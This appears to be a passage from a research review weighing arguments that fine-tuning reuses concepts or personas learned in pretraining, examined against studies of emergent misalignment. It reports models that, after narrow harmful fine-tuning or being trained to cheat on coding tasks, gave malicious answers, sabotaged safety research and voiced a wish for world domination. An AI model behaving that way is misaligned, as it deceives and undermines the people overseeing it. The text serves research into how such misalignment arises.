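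A change that takes few bits to describe alters few weights if the code describes each changed weight separately, but many codes don't. "Reverse the sign of every weight in this layer" is a short description, but it changes about 16.8 million weights in a layer with 4,096 rows and columns. Even if only a few weights change, they may have to change a lot, so the third line doesn't establish a small parameter distance either.

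Gradient descent can change a few weights in few steps only if the loss falls steeply as those weights change. The model whose horizon depends on one number is an extreme case where this condition fails, because that number has no gradient. A more ordinary case is the single weight in the earlier example, which took about 100,000 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1.

We can infer that a change to few weights needs few examples only if the list of possible changes is short and was fixed before anyone looked at the data. With 50-bit addresses, the Occam bound required about 3,765 examples. If training can instead set any 20 of a trillion weights to new 16-bit values, specifying the values takes 320 bits and identifying the weights takes about 736 more. The same guarantee then requires about 73,500 examples, which must also distinguish the concept from its rivals.

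The conclusion after the final "so" follows only if the wanted concept is the easiest solution for gradient descent to learn, by whatever measure training really follows. The concept may take few steps to learn while a proxy takes even fewer, as in the two-weight example.

One way to test the argument is to replace "the concept" with "what a human rater would say". A pretrained language model probably has that concept too, so all five lines remain equally plausible. Because the argument works equally well for the intended goal and this rival, it gives no reason to expect either one.

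### Arguing within one measure

Defenders of reuse can avoid most of these problems by choosing one measure and using it for every comparison. A review posted under *Alignment By Default* does this for Wentworth's argument. It considers a learner with many observations to predict but few labels. The rule behind the labels may be complicated on its own but short given a good model of the observations. If so, the observations reduce the number of labels the learner needs. Wentworth broadly agrees, and replies that human values don't have to take a particular mathematical form as long as they have "low marginal complexity" in a system that has learned many natural abstractions.

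This version uses conditional description length only to reach a conclusion about sample count:

1. Before seeing any labels, fix a code for concepts that is based on the pretrained model.
2. The wanted concept takes K bits in this code.
3. The learner chooses a concept of at most K bits that fits all the labels.
4. By the Occam bound, about 300 + 69K labels are then enough for the same guarantee as before.

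If pretraining reduces K from 10,000 to 50, it saves about 690,000 labels. This is a good argument that a network needs fewer examples when it already has a concept, and it doesn't require the wanted concept to be the easiest for gradient descent to learn. But a proxy that agrees with the concept in training would satisfy the guarantee just as well. The reviewer warns that pretraining can't reduce the number of labels to zero, and that the learner still needs a correct model of how the labels relate to human values.

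The third premise may also be false for gradient descent, which doesn't search through a list of concepts and can miss a short solution, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment.

Parameter distance could play the same role, and so could a penalty derived from the starting weights, like the one Declèves and colleagues found for their simple network. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues write that ordinary fine-tuning implicitly finds solutions close to the pretrained model. Their method adds an explicit penalty on distance, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that gradient descent favours nearby solutions.

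Someone who argues that training will reuse an existing concept would still have to show that pointing the goal at the wanted concept takes a smaller change to the weights than pointing it at the model's representation of what a rater would say. One possible test is to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, one with labels that fit only the wanted concept and the other with labels that fit only the raters' likely answers, and compare how far the weights move.

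## The argument that training selects a persona learned in pretraining

To predict text well, a language model has to imitate many kinds of speaker, including helpful experts, rude strangers and fictional villains. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call these simulated characters personas and argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their argument resembles the pointer arguments, except that the model already has a whole character instead of a single concept.

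The formal statement of the persona selection model has four parts:

1. Pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas. This includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant, which could be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each training example pairs an input with a response. Training on it makes personas that would give this response more probable, and the others less probable.
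3. The result is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can shift it further.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key influence on how the AI system behaves.

The theory leaves room for post-training to teach new skills, and it doesn't claim to explain all of a system's behaviour.

### Why selection would be cheaper

Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect post-training to select a persona learned in pretraining. Pretraining teaches the network to simulate agents with many different goals, so it can easily simulate one more. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as some human-like character plausibly might. Finally, they think deep learning probably has an inductive bias towards reusing mechanisms the network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

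They call reuse "simple and effective" but don't define simplicity or name a measure of it. "Simple" suggests description length, while the comparison with evolution suggests parameter distance or step count, because evolution makes small changes to existing bodies. The third reason also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a bias towards reuse is what the argument has to explain.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, in which fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. This version does imply a measure, conditional description length, because the pretrained model's probabilities for different personas define a code. It also implies how many training examples are needed to make one persona more probable than another. Suppose a helpful persona starts out 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one, but the malicious one is twice as likely to give each response in the training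 data. Ten examples are enough to make the malicious persona more probable, because they multiply its relative odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

They consider the strict view somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a question about dice and a request for help with a mass poisoning. The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads", which led to the dice question, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the message, the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. This experiment fits the strict view badly because learning about the Assistant's character shouldn't change a prediction about a user's coin flip.

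### A broad solution and a narrow one

The main test of the theory is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful data set makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

The model could fit such data in at least two ways, by misbehaving only when writing code or by misbehaving in general. If all the examples involve code, none of them rules out either solution, so the number of examples can't explain why training so often finds the general one.

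The persona explanation is that people who sabotage code are more likely than others to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on sabotaged code makes personas with those traits more probable. If so, changing what an example implies about its author should change the result. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, describes such a case. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. It did neither when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, since cheating on request doesn't imply malice. The result supports the idea that examples serve as evidence about a character during fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether that character is close in parameter distance or quick to reach.

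One objection is that the theory could also have explained the result if fine-tuning on insecure code had produced a sloppy but well-meaning Assistant, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. Defenders can reply that fine-tuning only has to make malice more probable than it was before, and that the training examples look more deliberate than ordinary mistakes. The theory would still be more convincing if it had predicted emergent misalignment before anyone observed it.

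### Old features and quick recovery

There is fairly direct evidence that emergent misalignment uses features from pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate features. They found several "misaligned persona" features. The toxic persona feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Marks and colleagues point out that this feature also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

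Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of such features in OLMo-3-7B. They had the model write as a character with some trait and as one with the opposite trait, and took the difference between its average activity in the two cases. This gave usable directions for traits such as "evil" within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the activity of the fully post-trained model made it express the trait more strongly. The directions changed later in pretraining, however, and the cosine similarity between the earliest ones and those at the end was only about 0.3.

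Both studies support the claim that training reuses old features, but neither tests what made those features easy to use, so the results don't favour any one of the five measures. Marks and colleagues also warn that old features may be easier to interpret than ones learned in post-training, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of old ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. Such a small number is more consistent with eliciting an old behaviour than with teaching a new one. But this sample count measures how easily a model returns to good behaviour, which may differ from how easily it learned to misbehave.

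The count may also depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples, or 5 steps, and then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the answers were of similar length, the risky advice did misalign the model a second time. They conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappears with this control, although their graph of the length-matched runs still shows the model recovering soon.

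This result shows that a small sample count can't be taken at face value unless the good and bad examples are similar in form. The experiment used one model and mainly one data set, so it doesn't establish that the recovery Wang and colleagues found was an artifact.

### What small adapters can show

Very small adapters can cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, and also found it in models with only 0.5 billion weights. At 16 bits per number, a rank-1 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 bits.

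This puts an upper limit on conditional description length but not on parameter distance. For example, Rao and colleagues multiplied their rank-1 update by 256, following earlier work.

The fact that the broad solution fits into a small adapter also doesn't explain why training prefers it to the narrow one. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues put rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Six of the adapters contributed to general misalignment, while two specialized in misbehaviour within the training domain. Narrow misbehaviour therefore seems to fit into adapters of the same size. An argument from description length would need evidence that the broad solution fits into an adapter too small for the narrow one.

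### Changing the learning schedule

If the model reached the broad solution only because of a particular training route, a different route might avoid it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning schedules, some of which repeatedly lowered and raised the learning rate. No schedule gave meaningfully better alignment on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. Small apparent exceptions shrank in larger samples, which suggests they were mostly noise.

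This looks like low path dependence, unlike McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs, which ended with very different strategies. But it is weak evidence against step count. Every run started from the same model and used the same data, so the broad solution could have been the quickest to reach under all 29 schedules. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs may have reached different minima that all cause broad misbehaviour. They cite earlier work that directly compared the broad and narrow solutions and found the broad one easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

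The persona explanation does not easily account for another of their results. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each chemistry question on a question-and-answer website. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, even though a popular chemistry answer is little evidence that its author is malicious. Fine-tuning may also make a model forget some of its earlier safety training, regardless of what the new data imply about the Assistant.

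They also compared how harmless each model's answers to each question were before post-training and after the harmful fine-tuning. The correlation averaged about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions, so the pretrained model's tendencies explain only a small part of where misalignment appears. Different harmful data sets also lead to noticeably different scores on some questions, which wouldn't happen if those tendencies explained everything.

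### Changing the pretraining data

A more direct test of the theory is to change how often the bad behaviour appears in the pretraining data. This is too expensive with a large language model, so *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a small one on an artificial language.

Each prompt uses made-up tokens to describe a sequence of hidden "steps", and each task asks for certain steps from the sequence. A domain determines which steps can occur and in what order. Every task has two valid answers. In one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step and the "misaligned" answer is the first. After pretraining, the researchers taught the model to give aligned answers everywhere. They then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain and measured how far misaligned answers spread to other domains.

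| Share of misaligned answers in pretraining | Spread to other domains, hardest task | As a share of the rate in the fine-tuned domain |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | About 7% | 20% |
| 100% | About 15% | 37% |

On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Experience in pretraining can therefore make a behaviour spread more widely, as the persona selection model predicts, but the effect depended on the task.

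As with Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models, the result doesn't favour a particular measure, because additional pretraining examples could make the misaligned answers easier for gradient descent to find by several measures at once.

It also casts doubt on whether broad misbehaviour requires a persona in any ordinary sense. The artificial language has no personas, and neither kind of answer is harmful. Fine-tuning on one domain still affected others, perhaps because the model used the same computation for a task in every domain.

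Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They fine-tuned larger models on harmful answers for one combination of topic and task, such as medical advice or critiques of financial claims. The misbehaviour spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A malicious character would presumably be malicious in summaries as well as in advice, although a summary leaves less room for harm.

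### One malicious persona or many

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the persona explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each test prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. They calculated the correlation on groups of prompts and reported the best layer for each model, so the answer to a single prompt would be harder to predict.

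This distance is between activations, not parameters. The two may be related, because the neural tangent kernel of a final linear layer is the dot product of its input activations. A bias towards nearby solutions would therefore produce roughly the result Li and colleagues found, although they used a similarity measure other than the dot product and looked at earlier layers.

The comparison with prompted personas is less convincing. Ordinary models instructed to act evil had an average correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. But the figures for individual prompted models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in Olmo-3.1-32B, prompting gave almost exactly the same correlation as fine-tuning.

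A better argument concerns the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that removing the direction found in one misaligned model also reduced misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on different data. Li and colleagues later found that this doesn't always work. In Olmo, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. The model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

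So different data sets can cause broad misbehaviour in different ways, which is evidence against a single "evil" feature that all such fine-tuning amplifies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same in models' behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

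Neither result refutes the persona selection model, because it predicts a distribution over personas, which could differ for each data set. That flexibility is also a weakness, since almost any pattern of misbehaviour fits some mixture of personas. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of broad generalization as "contested". Other proposed explanations include the intent implied by the data and properties of the training process. Researchers have tested each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so the existing results can't show which is right.

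### What personas add to the case for reuse

This evidence supports one of the two claims about reuse, the one about old and new features. But the network learned both helpful and malicious characters in pretraining, so their age can't explain which one it ends up simulating. In these experiments, the training data determined which one, and sometimes changing only the wording of the prompts was enough to change the result.

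To find out which measure describes how training selects a solution, researchers would need a broad solution and a narrow one that fit the same data equally well but that the measures rank differently. For example, the broad solution might be closer to the starting weights but take more steps to reach. None of the experiments above creates such a conflict. The learning schedules change the path training takes but don't establish how far each solution is from the starting weights, and the pretraining experiment may change several measures at once.

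The case for reuse may also hold only for the amount of post-training that current models receive. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunities to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. They didn't notice their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausibly will.
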